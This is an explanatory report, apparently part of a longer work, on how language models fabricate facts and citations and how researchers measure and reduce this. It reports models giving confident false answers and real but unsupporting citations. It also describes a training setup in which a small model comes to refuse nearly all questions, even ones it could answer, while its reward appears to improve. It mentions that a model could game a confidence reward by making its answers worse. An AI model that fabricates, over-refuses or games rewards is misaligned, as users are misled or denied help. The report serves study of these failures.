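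Interventions support half of this account. When the researchers made the answer-promoting components ten times stronger, the models almost stopped abstaining on answerable questions, as we would expect if those components cause the model to answer. But making the abstention-promoting components even a thousand times stronger hardly reduced the number of unanswerable questions that the models answered. The sorting method also doesn't establish that these components push towards "I don't know", because it depends on how a component's effect differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, not on the direction of the effect. So I would treat the claim that the abstention-promoting components act too late as a hypothesis.

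In any case, a small program trained to read the activity of these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model at deciding whether to answer or abstain, and it also worked on benchmarks it had not been trained on. The model evidently contains information about whether a question is answerable that it doesn't fully use.

This is limited evidence about fabricated facts because of the questions used. One set has no definite answers, and the other two come with a text that lacks the necessary information. None asks for an ordinary fact that was absent from the training text, such as an obscure person's birthday. A model may detect that information is missing from a supplied text much more easily than it detects a gap in what it learned in training.

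### Where the explanations compete

All of these accounts predict fewer errors on facts that the training text repeats often, and none implies that a model that can abstain must fabricate. They differ on what the model lacks, which affects the choice of remedy. If the fact was never in the training text, more reasoning can't recover it, and the model has to search or abstain. If the model has stored the fact but can't recall it, reasoning may help, and a model trained to abstain whenever its first attempt fails would withhold answers it could have given. If the model already has a usable signal that it should abstain, the easiest remedy is to make it act on that signal.

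The explanations based on training text also can't account for why assistants with similar knowledge behave so differently. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon both lacked many of the answers, but when they did, Claude was about six times as likely to give a false one. Rare facts may account for most of the gaps in both models' knowledge, but whether a model gives a false answer when it doesn't know the right one seems to depend far more on what its developer did after pretraining.

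## Can a model tell when it does not know?

A developer who wants a model to abstain when it would be wrong needs a signal that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers have found several such signals, even in old models. But the signal values for right and wrong answers overlap, so a model that acts on them also withholds some right answers. The share of right answers withheld ranges from a few percent to almost all.

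### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. To measure it, researchers sort a model's answers by confidence, divide them into groups, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. The average of these gaps is the expected calibration error. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used ten groups of equal size. This invented example has thirty answers in three groups:

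| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident ten | 30% | 2 | 20% | 10 points |
| Middle ten | 60% | 5 | 50% | 10 points |
| Most confident ten | 90% | 6 | 60% | 30 points |

The calibration error is (10 + 10 + 30)/3, or about 17 points. The model is overconfident throughout, especially when its confidence is highest.

A model can have a low calibration error and still fabricate often. In the example from Kalai and colleagues, a perfectly calibrated model was wrong every time. A model that was always right but always stated 0% confidence would have a calibration error of 100%. A low error also doesn't make the stated confidence useful. If the model in the other example, which got 13 of 30 questions right, had stated 43% confidence in every answer, its overall calibration would have been almost perfect, but nobody could have used that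 figure to decide which answers to trust.

Researchers therefore also report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In the example it is 0.68, counting ties as half. Relabelling the three groups as 20%, 50% and 60% would remove the calibration error but leave the AUROC at 0.68. A developer with some marked answers can fairly easily repair poor calibration, but needs a better measure of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones more reliably.

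### The probability of the words

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the words of its answer. This measure works best when each answer can take only one form. Kadavath and colleagues gave Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and used the probability of each letter. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got worse. The largest model chose the new option too rarely, even after seeing examples.

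On medical exam questions, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy more closely than GPT-3.5's did, according to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023). Of the answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right, compared with only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability.

Post-training can spoil this calibration, as it did for GPT-4. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example replies were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further to prefer some replies over others, was significantly miscalibrated. Pretraining and fine-tuning on example replies penalise a model for giving inaccurate probabilities, but preference training does not.

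Kadavath and colleagues found that an assistant trained on human preferences seemed very badly calibrated, but that raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. A higher temperature setting makes the model's probabilities more even. At 2.5, odds of 1,000 to 1 between two options become about 16 to 1, so a confidence of 99.9% falls to 94%.

Later models showed the same overconfidence. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini returned a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of the questions in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and that GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. A statistical correction brought GPT-4o's calibration error below 5% on every benchmark in the study, but no such correction can rank answers that start with the same score.

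In free-form answers, a low probability can also reflect uncertainty about the wording rather than the fact. A model may divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", although both give the same answer.

### Asking the model

A tester can also ask the model how sure it is. In one version, the tester shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability the model assigns to "true". Kadavath and colleagues call this P(True). Without solved examples, P(True) tended to stay near 50% whatever the answer. With examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and it improved again when the model first saw five of its own attempts at the question. For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

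In the other version, the model states a percentage. This needs no access to the model's probabilities, but the percentages have been poorly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues noted in 2025 that most models on Humanity's Last Exam had calibration errors above 70%. The four leading models they tested on SimpleQA were also overconfident. One possible reason is that a stated confidence reflects how committed a model is to its answer more than whether the answer is right. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this finding to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran and colleagues, 2026).

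Badly calibrated percentages can still help sort answers. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, list the information each question required and rate their confidence in each piece. A model then answered only if its average rating reached a threshold. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, the models still answered about 94% of the questions when the threshold rose from 50% to 80%, but 87.6% when it rose to 90%. Almost all the useful variation was at the top of the scale, so a user who took "80% sure" literally would have set the threshold far too low.

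### Agreement among repeated answers

A model's guesses tend to vary from one reply to the next. Asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, one model sometimes replied "KRAS G12C", which is right, and sometimes "KRAS G12D". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measure that ignores differences in wording:

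1. The model answers the question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A second model compares the answers. Two answers go into the same cluster if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one.
3. The researchers add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, or simply count the answers if the probabilities aren't available.
4. They calculate the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is each cluster's share.

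If ten answers all have the same meaning, their entropy is 0. If six share one meaning, three share another and one differs from both, the entropy is 0.90. If all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on six open models and five sets of questions, without giving the models any documents. The table gives the average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

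| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with solved examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the wording, ignoring meaning | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.687 |

Clustering by meaning evidently helps, since performance drops by about a tenth of a point without it. But it can also raise false alarms. When a model gave the launch date of a British television service as "1998" in some replies and "1 October 1998" in others, the method wrongly treated these as different answers and flagged the model as uncertain.

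Semantic entropy can't catch an error that a model makes every time, such as a popular myth. Farquhar and colleagues designed it only for arbitrary errors, and their results suggest that such errors were common in models of the time, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The method also takes a lot of computation, because every question needs ten extra answers and a round of comparisons.

### Reading the activations

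A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. A probe is a small program trained to use these numbers to predict whether the model will be right. Once trained, it adds almost no computation to each answer.

Kadavath and colleagues developed an early method similar to the probe, called P(IK), with IK short for "I know". They trained it to predict how likely the model was to answer a question correctly, before the model answered. They had the model answer each TriviaQA question 30 times and used the share of right answers as the target. They then added an output for this prediction and fine-tuned the whole model along with it. On new TriviaQA questions, the AUROC was 0.86. On school maths problems it was only 0.62, rising to 0.75 when the training included several other kinds of task. P(IK) rose when the researchers supplied a document that contained the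 answer.

Such a predictor might be learning which questions are hard for any model rather than what this one knows. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining text. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, so the predictions contain some information about the particular model, but the effect was small. P(IK) can also be high without knowledge. A model asked for a number between 1 and 100 that isn't prime will be right about three quarters of the time if it picks at random.

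Wagner found a clearer advantage for probes on questions that a model shouldn't answer. On a set with obviously unanswerable questions, probes of five models reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. Some of that may reflect wording, since a program given only the words of the questions reached 0.87. The Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false premise, are a better test because the questions with and without false premises come from the same forum. On these, probes reached 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the words alone and at most 0.58 for the probability of the model's answer. The models answered questions with false premises as fluently as sound ones, and asking them directly whether the premise was sound gave at most 0.67.

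Confidence in an answer therefore isn't enough to decide when to abstain, because it separates right answers from wrong ones but doesn't show whether the question had a good answer. Wagner used the probe to decide when a model should challenge a premise, which tripled the share of its challenges that were justified.

All these probes were tested on fairly small models, and outsiders can't normally read the activations of commercial ones. More recently, *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also favours probes. In open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that the researchers had trained for accuracy, probes were the most consistent signal, though semantic entropy did better in some cases. P(True) did better than the plain probability of the words. The probe had the advantage of being trained on questions similar to the test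 questions, and Farquhar and colleagues found that such classifiers do worse when the questions change.

### Acting on the signal

The simplest approach is to tell the model to abstain when unsure. OpenAI's birthday question included this instruction, but DeepSeek-V3 still invented three dates. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more careful version, with fifteen examples in the prompt. Four of them were questions that the same model had got wrong, paired with the answer "I don't know". GPT-5.1's choice of when to abstain had an average AUROC of only 0.63 across six sets of questions. Asking the model "Are you sure?" after it had answered raised this to 0.67.

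Their own method asks the model each question in two ways and compares the answers. The questions need several facts, for example which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The model first answers directly, then answers again with the question broken into steps: who the founding members were, what their capitals are, and which lies furthest north. If the two final answers differ, the program replies "I don't know". For GPT-5.1, the average AUROC was 0.73, or 0.76 when the program also abstained if the model replied that it wasn't sure.

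The method catches more errors than repeating the same prompt. When Madhwal and colleagues sampled several direct answers and looked for a majority, disagreement reliably indicated an error, but most errors occurred without any disagreement. Abstaining seems wiser than switching to the second answer, because both answers were wrong in 67% of the disagreements they examined in leading models.

The table shows what three approaches cost per hundred questions, calculated from the published results. The first row is for the check used in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, which required two replies to the same question to agree.

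| Rule for answering | Model and questions | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two replies agree | Gemini 3 Pro, SimpleQA | 10 | 19 |
| Two prompting styles agree | GPT-5.1, HotpotQA | 7 | 18 |
| Two prompting styles agree | GPT-5.1, MuSiQue | 9 | 28 |
| Two prompting styles agree | GPT-5.1, Mintaka | 2 | 4 |
| Stated confidence averages 90% | Eleven models, TruthfulQA | 8 | 4 |

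Şenol's method is the only one here that withholds more right answers than wrong ones, so it is worth using only if a wrong answer does about twice as much harm as a right answer does good. It is still much better than withholding the same number of answers at random, which would have lost about eleven right answers and avoided fewer than two wrong ones. The table doesn't show that stated confidence is a worse signal than disagreement, because the models were right on 87% of these questions, which left few errors to find.

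Comparing prompting styles uses 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer. Madhwal and colleagues also checked by hand that each question had been broken down correctly, which a deployed system couldn't do. The method suits weak models less well. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B's two answers disagreed on a third of the questions it had answered correctly the first time, compared with about a tenth for GPT-5.1.

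### Adjustable abstention without special training

A developer can instead train a model to decide when to abstain. Comparing such a model with one that uses a threshold is difficult because the two may answer different numbers of questions. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first makes fewer errors and the second gets more questions right overall, but the second might do as well as the first if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

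They therefore compared methods with each answering the same share of questions. Their own method first trains the model only to be right, giving it no credit for abstaining. It then fits a probe to the trained model and withholds any answer that scores below a threshold, which the developer can change at any time. The table compares this method with three that train models to abstain. Results are averaged over three open models and three sets of questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA), and error rates are percentages of the answers given.

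| Abstention training method | Questions answered | Error rate of that method | Original model with semantic entropy | Accuracy training with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0 | 23.6 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 56% | 26.9 | 31.3 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 41% | 32.0 | 24.6 | 22.6 |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than applying a threshold to the original model. TruthRL, which adds a point for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer, did better than the threshold, but mainly because its training had also improved its answers. It was no better at choosing which questions to decline. The original model had got about 84% of the declined questions wrong, and the share was the same with semantic entropy, so about one in six abstentions under either method gave up a correct answer.

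The two-stage approach outperforms TruthRL only slightly, and it lost 10 of 27 individual comparisons. A stronger reason to use it is its adjustable threshold. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered changed by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases. Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, so the probe has to be fitted afterwards.

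### When training teaches a model to refuse everything

The scoring rules that Kalai and colleagues recommend for tests can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model tries replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. An ideal learner would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded the threshold set by L, the error penalty. But Che and colleagues show that a real model can end up refusing to answer almost every question.

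Researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. The model's first word committed it to either answering or refusing. On 500 other questions that it could answer well, the median probability that it would answer fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. Refusals replaced nearly all of its right answers, even though it was still right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer.

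The explanation lies in how training adjusts the model. Let p be the probability of answering, and v the internal score that determines p. Training pushes v in proportion to

p(1 − p) × [m − β(v − v₀)],

where m is the average number of points from answering, v₀ is the score before training, and β is the strength of a standard safeguard (the KL penalty) that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour. The hard questions have a negative m and push v down. Because the model uses many of the same weights for all questions, the scores for easy questions fall too. For those, the expression in brackets is positive and should push v back up, but the factor in front shrinks as p falls. It is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.001 when p is 0.1%. The reward for answering and the safeguard fade together.

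When the model stops answering, a developer might not notice, because the average reward rises from below zero to zero, which looks like progress. To confirm the cause, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones. In a single run, a model with 7 billion parameters also stopped answering within ten steps, and it did not start again for about 6,000 steps.

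A common training technique can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty. It generates a group of replies to the same question, then rescales each score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose four of five replies abstain, scoring 0, and the fifth is wrong. With a penalty of 9, the average is −1.8 and the standard deviation is 3.6, so the wrong reply's rescaled score is (−9 + 1.8)/3.6 = −2. With a penalty of 1, it is also −2. Once a model rarely answers, it is therefore trained as if L were 1, and learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, however large a penalty the developer chose.

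Such rewards don't always cause collapse. TruthRL reduced fabrication without it, and Che and colleagues attribute the lack of collapse to TruthRL's penalty of 1 and probably to easier training questions. They built their own mixture to meet the conditions for collapse, and they didn't test models that phrase refusals freely. But the main condition, that answering everything loses points on average, becomes easier to meet as the penalty rises. For example, a model that is right 68% of the time would gain points on average by answering everything if the penalty were 1, but lose points if it were 3.

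As a remedy, they propose making the model answer every question during training and learn a separate confidence score, with the threshold applied only when people use the model. The reward for the confidence score is 1 − (y − c)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, this reward is highest when the confidence matches the probability that the answer is right. Right answers receive an additional reward, because otherwise a model could gain points on hard questions by making its answers worse and reporting low confidence in them. In three runs with the small model, this training raised accuracy from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions answered at the chosen threshold from 47% to about 80%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's activations, so it is untested whether a model trained this way could state its confidence reliably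 in words.

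## How are long answers and answers with sources checked?

A SimpleQA reply gets a single label, which works because each question asks for a single fact. A biography or a summary of a court case contains many facts, often some right and some wrong. If one wrong date made a whole biography "incorrect", it would score no better than one the model had invented entirely. Testers therefore split long answers into separate claims and check each one. If the answer cites sources, they can also check whether each source exists and whether it supports the claim it is cited for.

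### Scoring claim by claim

Suppose a model writes this about an imaginary botanist: "Ilse Maartens was a Belgian botanist, born in Ghent in 1871. She studied at Leiden, named four species of moss and was much loved by her students. She died in 1940." A checker splits the text into claims and compares them with a reference source, such as an encyclopaedia.

| Claim | Reference source | Result |
|---|---|---|
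| She was Belgian | Belgian | Supported |
| She was a botanist | Botanist | Supported |
| She was born in Ghent | Ghent | Supported |
| She was born in 1871 | 1871 | Supported |
| She studied at Leiden | Leuven | Not supported |
| She named four species of moss | Nothing on this | Not supported |
| Her students loved her | Not looked up | Dropped as opinion |
| She died in 1940 | 1940 | Supported |

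The source supports five of the seven checkable claims, so the biography scores 5/7, or 71%. A claim marked "not supported" may still be true, since Maartens may have named four mosses that the encyclopaedia doesn't mention.

*FActScore* (2023) introduced a score of this kind. It calculates the share of claims in each reply that the source supports, then averages this share over a model's replies, leaving out prompts that the model declined to answer. Because checking claims by hand was slow and expensive, the paper also developed an automatic version. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains, the method assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself.

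Because the score counts all claims equally, it depends on how finely the checker splits the text. If the checker had kept the first sentence about Maartens whole, there would be only four checkable claims, two of them supported, and the same biography would score 50%.

A bigger problem is that the score measures only precision, the share of the model's claims that are right. A model that wrote only "Ilse Maartens was a Belgian botanist" would score 100%. *FActScore* acknowledges that a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts or abstaining too often, and leaves measuring missing facts to later work.

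### Counting the facts that should be there

LongFact, a 2024 test of long answers, addresses this by setting a number of facts, K, that a good answer should contain. Its developers chose values of K based on the answer length people prefer. If a checker finds S supported claims among T checked, precision is S/T and recall is S/K, capped at 100%. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two, which equals 2S/(T + K) when S is no larger than K. With K = 10, the full biography of Maartens scores 10/17, or 59%, and the one-sentence version scores 4/12, or 33%.

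Including recall in the score changed the ranking of models in the launch results that Bang and colleagues report. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8%, but with K = 64 it scored only 73.5, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0. Because recall can't exceed 100%, GPT-4 Turbo needed a precision of at least 90.5% to reach that score, so the two models were about equally precise. Haiku scored lower because its answers contained fewer supported facts, roughly 39 each. Scores also depend on K, and GPT-4 Turbo's fell to 66.4 with K = 178.

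F1@K counts any supported fact, however trivial, so a model can still raise its score by padding its answer. Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmarks, released in December 2025, include an image test that avoids this by having people list the facts each answer needs. For a photograph of a Mexican locomotive, the answer must identify the engine and say that it was introduced in 1949. One model identified the engine but gave the wrong years, so it covered only half of the essential facts. Another reply covered every essential fact about a mural but failed because it gave the wrong position and colour for the artist's signature.

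A reply counts as accurate in this test only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing. Cheng and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts in 68.4% of replies and avoided contradictions in 57.3%. GPT-5 covered the essential facts less often (59.9%) but avoided contradictions more often (64.7%). Overall accuracy was similar, at 46.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 44.1% for GPT-5. The grader model's judgments are less reliable here than on short answers, and more than a third of the contradictions it reported were false alarms.

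### Finding evidence on the web

No single reference source covers everything a model might write about. LongFact's automatic checker, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), searches Google instead:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own.
2. For each claim, the model writes a search query and receives short extracts from the results.
3. It writes further queries based on what it has found so far, up to a total of five.
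4. It decides whether the results support the claim.

This works well for facts that appear in encyclopaedias. But SAFE reads only the extracts, not the full pages, so it may reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built a checker that opens the pages.

Their checker also searches up to five times for each claim, but it stops when it has enough evidence. At each step it can open about two web pages and one PDF. It then picks out the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words in all, and decides whether the cited source exists and matches its description, and whether it supports the claim. For example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrongly said that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the test's writers deliberately chose questions whose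 answers don't change.

To test the checker, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours extracting and labelling more than 120 claims from ten replies about research papers. The table gives the percentage of claims on which each pair agreed. "People" means the labels the two students settled on together.

| Comparison | Is the reference right? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5 | 92.5 |
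| SAFE and people | 94.0 | 81.8 |
| An OpenAI model with web search, and people | 98.0 | 84.9 |
| HalluHard's checker and people | 97.0 | 87.9 |

Opening the full source seems to help with the harder decision, although the gap between SAFE and the new checker is only seven or eight claims. The new checker costs about a third as much as the OpenAI model. Its verdicts still differ from people's on about one claim in eight, so small differences between models on HalluHard mean little.

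### HalluHard

HalluHard contains 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a court should admit testimony that a mechanic accused of assault had planned to be a thousand miles away. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. Another language model writes a follow-up question based on the conversation after each of the first two replies, so every conversation has three replies. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

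To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations in each of the first three subjects and checked up to five claims from each reply. A claim counted as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the source didn't support the claim. Code rarely has citations, so for programming they checked whole replies for software packages, functions or options that don't exist, and counted a reply as a hallucination if it had even one. The table shows the percentage of claims (for programming, replies) that counted as hallucinations.

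| Model | Average | Programming | Medicine | Research | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 71.0 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 31.7 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 46.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 44.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 53.8 | 32.2 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning and search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 35.6 |

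These models date from late 2025 or earlier. Even the best of them, with search, failed on three claims in ten.

A true claim fails if the model attaches the wrong source to it, so the rates don't measure the share of statements that are false. A model without search may well reproduce a fact correctly but not where it appeared. Requiring a citation then has much the same effect as the required fields in Usman's forms, because the model has to supply something it may not have. But the test checks only claims that come with a reference, so errors in uncited sentences don't count.

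Comparing HalluHard with LongFact shows how much the standard of checking matters. According to Fan and colleagues, models in the GPT-5 family had an error rate of about 1% on LongFact without search, but GPT-5 with reasoning failed on 87.3% of the claims about research papers in HalluHard. LongFact's topics are well documented, and evidence from anywhere on the web can support a claim. Obscure papers explain only part of the gap. Even if every claim about the little-cited papers had failed, roughly three quarters of the claims about the famous ones must also have failed to produce the overall rate.

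In law, research and medicine, models tended to fail more often in later replies. Fan and colleagues think this happens because a model builds on its own earlier mistakes. They found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first replies appeared again later. Most were not repeated, so copying can explain only part of the increase. In programming, the failure rate fell in later replies, perhaps because the follow-up questions were narrower.

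Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's failure rate in law, but not steadily. The rate was 46.4% with reasoning turned off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium effort and 25.7% at high effort. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models given more effort also cited more sources and made more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

### What search fixes and what it leaves

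When a good model's only problem is a missing fact that some web page states plainly, it will usually find the fact with search. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 answered about half of the SimpleQA questions correctly from memory. A version with reasoning and web search reached 95.1% on SimpleQA. About 3% of the questions have faulty answers, so little room remains for improvement.

HalluHard's results on research papers reveal a second kind of error that is harder to remove. The published rates make it possible to sort every hundred cited claims into three groups:

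| Per hundred claims about research papers | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference is wrong | 28.1 | 6.4 | 38.6 | 7.0 |
| The reference is right but doesn't support the claim | 47.2 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 22.6 |
| The reference is right and supports the claim | 24.7 | 47.4 | 16.0 | 70.4 |

Search removed more than three quarters of the wrong references for both models. But GPT-5.2 cited real sources that didn't support its claims almost as often with search as without. Opus 4.5 did so half as often.

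One reason is that a search result can give a model a paper's title and summary without the text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the links they found. Opus 4.5 also cited encyclopaedias much more often than GPT-5.2, which cited more research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the difference between the two models. If so, Opus scored better partly because it cited sources that are easier to read, and a specialist might prefer an answer based on the original papers.

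An unsupported claim with a real reference can mislead a reader more than one with an invented reference. A reader who looks up an invented paper will quickly find that it doesn't exist, but may have to read all of a real paper to find that it doesn't contain a particular result.

The failure rate was slightly higher with search in two cases, rising from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus 4.5 in programming and from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2 in law. Neither rise is large enough to establish that search did harm, but it clearly didn't help much in either case.

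### Testing memory, search and supplied documents separately

An open-book test can give the model text to read or let it find the text by searching. In 2022 Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues at DeepMind combined web search with the few-shot method used for GPT-3. Each example in the prompt contained a passage, a question and its answer, so the model could learn to base its reply on the passage. Newer assistants decide what to search for and when to stop.

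The FACTS benchmarks have separate tests for search, long answers based on a supplied document, closed-book questions and images. Google DeepMind published 3,513 of the examples, and the data science platform Kaggle keeps the rest private and runs the tests.

The search test has 1,884 questions, most of which require several steps. For example, to name the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* (*Grave of the Vampire*), the model has to identify the person, find the films and compare their dates. The builders made other questions harder by replacing a name with a description, such as asking for the birthplace of "Yoko Ono's spouse" instead of John Lennon's. They dropped every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. All models use Brave for search, so the scores reflect how well each model searches with the same engine.

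In the document test, introduced in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), the model receives a text of up to 32,000 tokens and is told to use nothing else. The test is meant to measure whether long answers stay accurate to the document while meeting the user's request. For example, a document on US court decisions about medical marijuana comes with the request "What did the first circuit conclude?" The people who wrote the requests avoided any that needed expert knowledge or mathematics, so a failure usually means that the model added or distorted something.

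The table gives accuracy at the launch of the full set, in rounded percentages.

| Model | Memory | Search | Supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76 | 84 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 | 64 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 78 | 70 |
| o3 | 57 | 75 | 36 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31 | 73 | 62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16 | 68 | 58 |

o3 and GPT-5 did about equally well from memory and with search, but o3 was only half as likely to give an accurate answer based on a document. Gemini 3 Pro greatly improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro in memory and search and was worse with documents. The official ranking averages these three scores and the image score, which hides such differences.

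By March 2026, the best scores had risen only slightly. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first for answering from memory (78.9%) and for answering with search (85.6%), and GPT-5.2 first for answering from supplied documents (76.2%).

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* urges caution because Google built the benchmarks and its own model came first. The private questions and Kaggle's role reduce the risk that a developer trained its model to suit the test. The builders also removed search questions that Gemini models could already answer, which if anything worked against Google and may be part of the reason Gemini 2.5 Pro did so poorly on that test. But Gemini models grade the replies in the memory and search tests, and nobody without ties to an AI company has repeated the work.

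### Do closed-book tests still matter?

The FACTS results give some support to the view that testing an assistant's memory is pointless if it can look up nearly any single fact. GPT-5-mini answered only 16% of the questions correctly from memory, yet it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search test. The memory scores would have misled someone choosing an assistant for research.

Defenders of closed-book tests reply that memory affects how well a model searches, as Jackson and colleagues' example of the acronym suggests. A model also has to recognise when it needs to search. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions, without search, about obscure papers and artworks and about ones the researchers had made up. Models often abstained on the invented items but tended to give false answers about the obscure ones, perhaps because the training data included a little about them, which made the models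 more likely to guess. If a model's decision to search also depends on how familiar the subject is, it may not search when it most needs to. The FACTS search test can't show whether this happens, because its questions are so hard that almost any model will recognise the need to search.

The FACTS results contain better evidence for keeping closed-book tests, though it concerns abstention rather than accuracy. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, the two OpenAI models that differed so much on SimpleQA, took both the memory test and the search test. The number of wrong answers here is the total minus correct answers and abstentions.

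| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, memory | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.6% |
| o4-mini, memory | 20.4% | 69.1% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, search | 67.9% | 9.6% | 22.5% |
| o4-mini, search | 66.2% | 26.6% | 7.2% |

With search, the two models were almost equally accurate, but o4-mini still gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. It still tended to guess, as it had in the closed-book test. Of the fifteen models, the four that abstained most often when answering from memory also abstained most often with search.

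Closed-book accuracy is therefore a poor guide to an assistant that searches. The record of wrong answers and abstentions is still informative, but it doesn't replace testing the assistant with search turned on. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on only 5.1% of the memory questions but on 21.5% of the search questions, so its closed-book result would have greatly overstated its tendency to guess when using search.

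## What can make a score misleading?

Two models can get different scores for reasons that have little to do with their factual knowledge. Earlier sections described the effects of prompt wording and grader mistakes. Scores also depend on whether the questions were in a model's training data, whether the reference answers are right, how the test's builders chose the questions, and luck.

### Test questions in the training text

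A closed-book test works only if the model's training data included the relevant facts. If the data also included the test questions and their answers, the score can be misleading, because the model may do well on those questions without doing any better on others about the same subjects. Researchers call this contamination.

The GPT-3 researchers tried to remove every passage of their training text that shared a run of 13 words with a test. A bug left some overlaps in, and retraining the model would have cost too much, so they measured the effect of the overlaps instead. They marked a question as "dirty" if it shared a run of words with any training document, and compared GPT-3's scores on dirty and clean questions. For the three question sets, the run was 8 to 11 words long.

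| Dataset | Share of questions marked dirty | Score on dirty questions | Score on clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 17% | 70.8% | 71.3% |
| WebQuestions | 21% | 41.6% | 41.5% |
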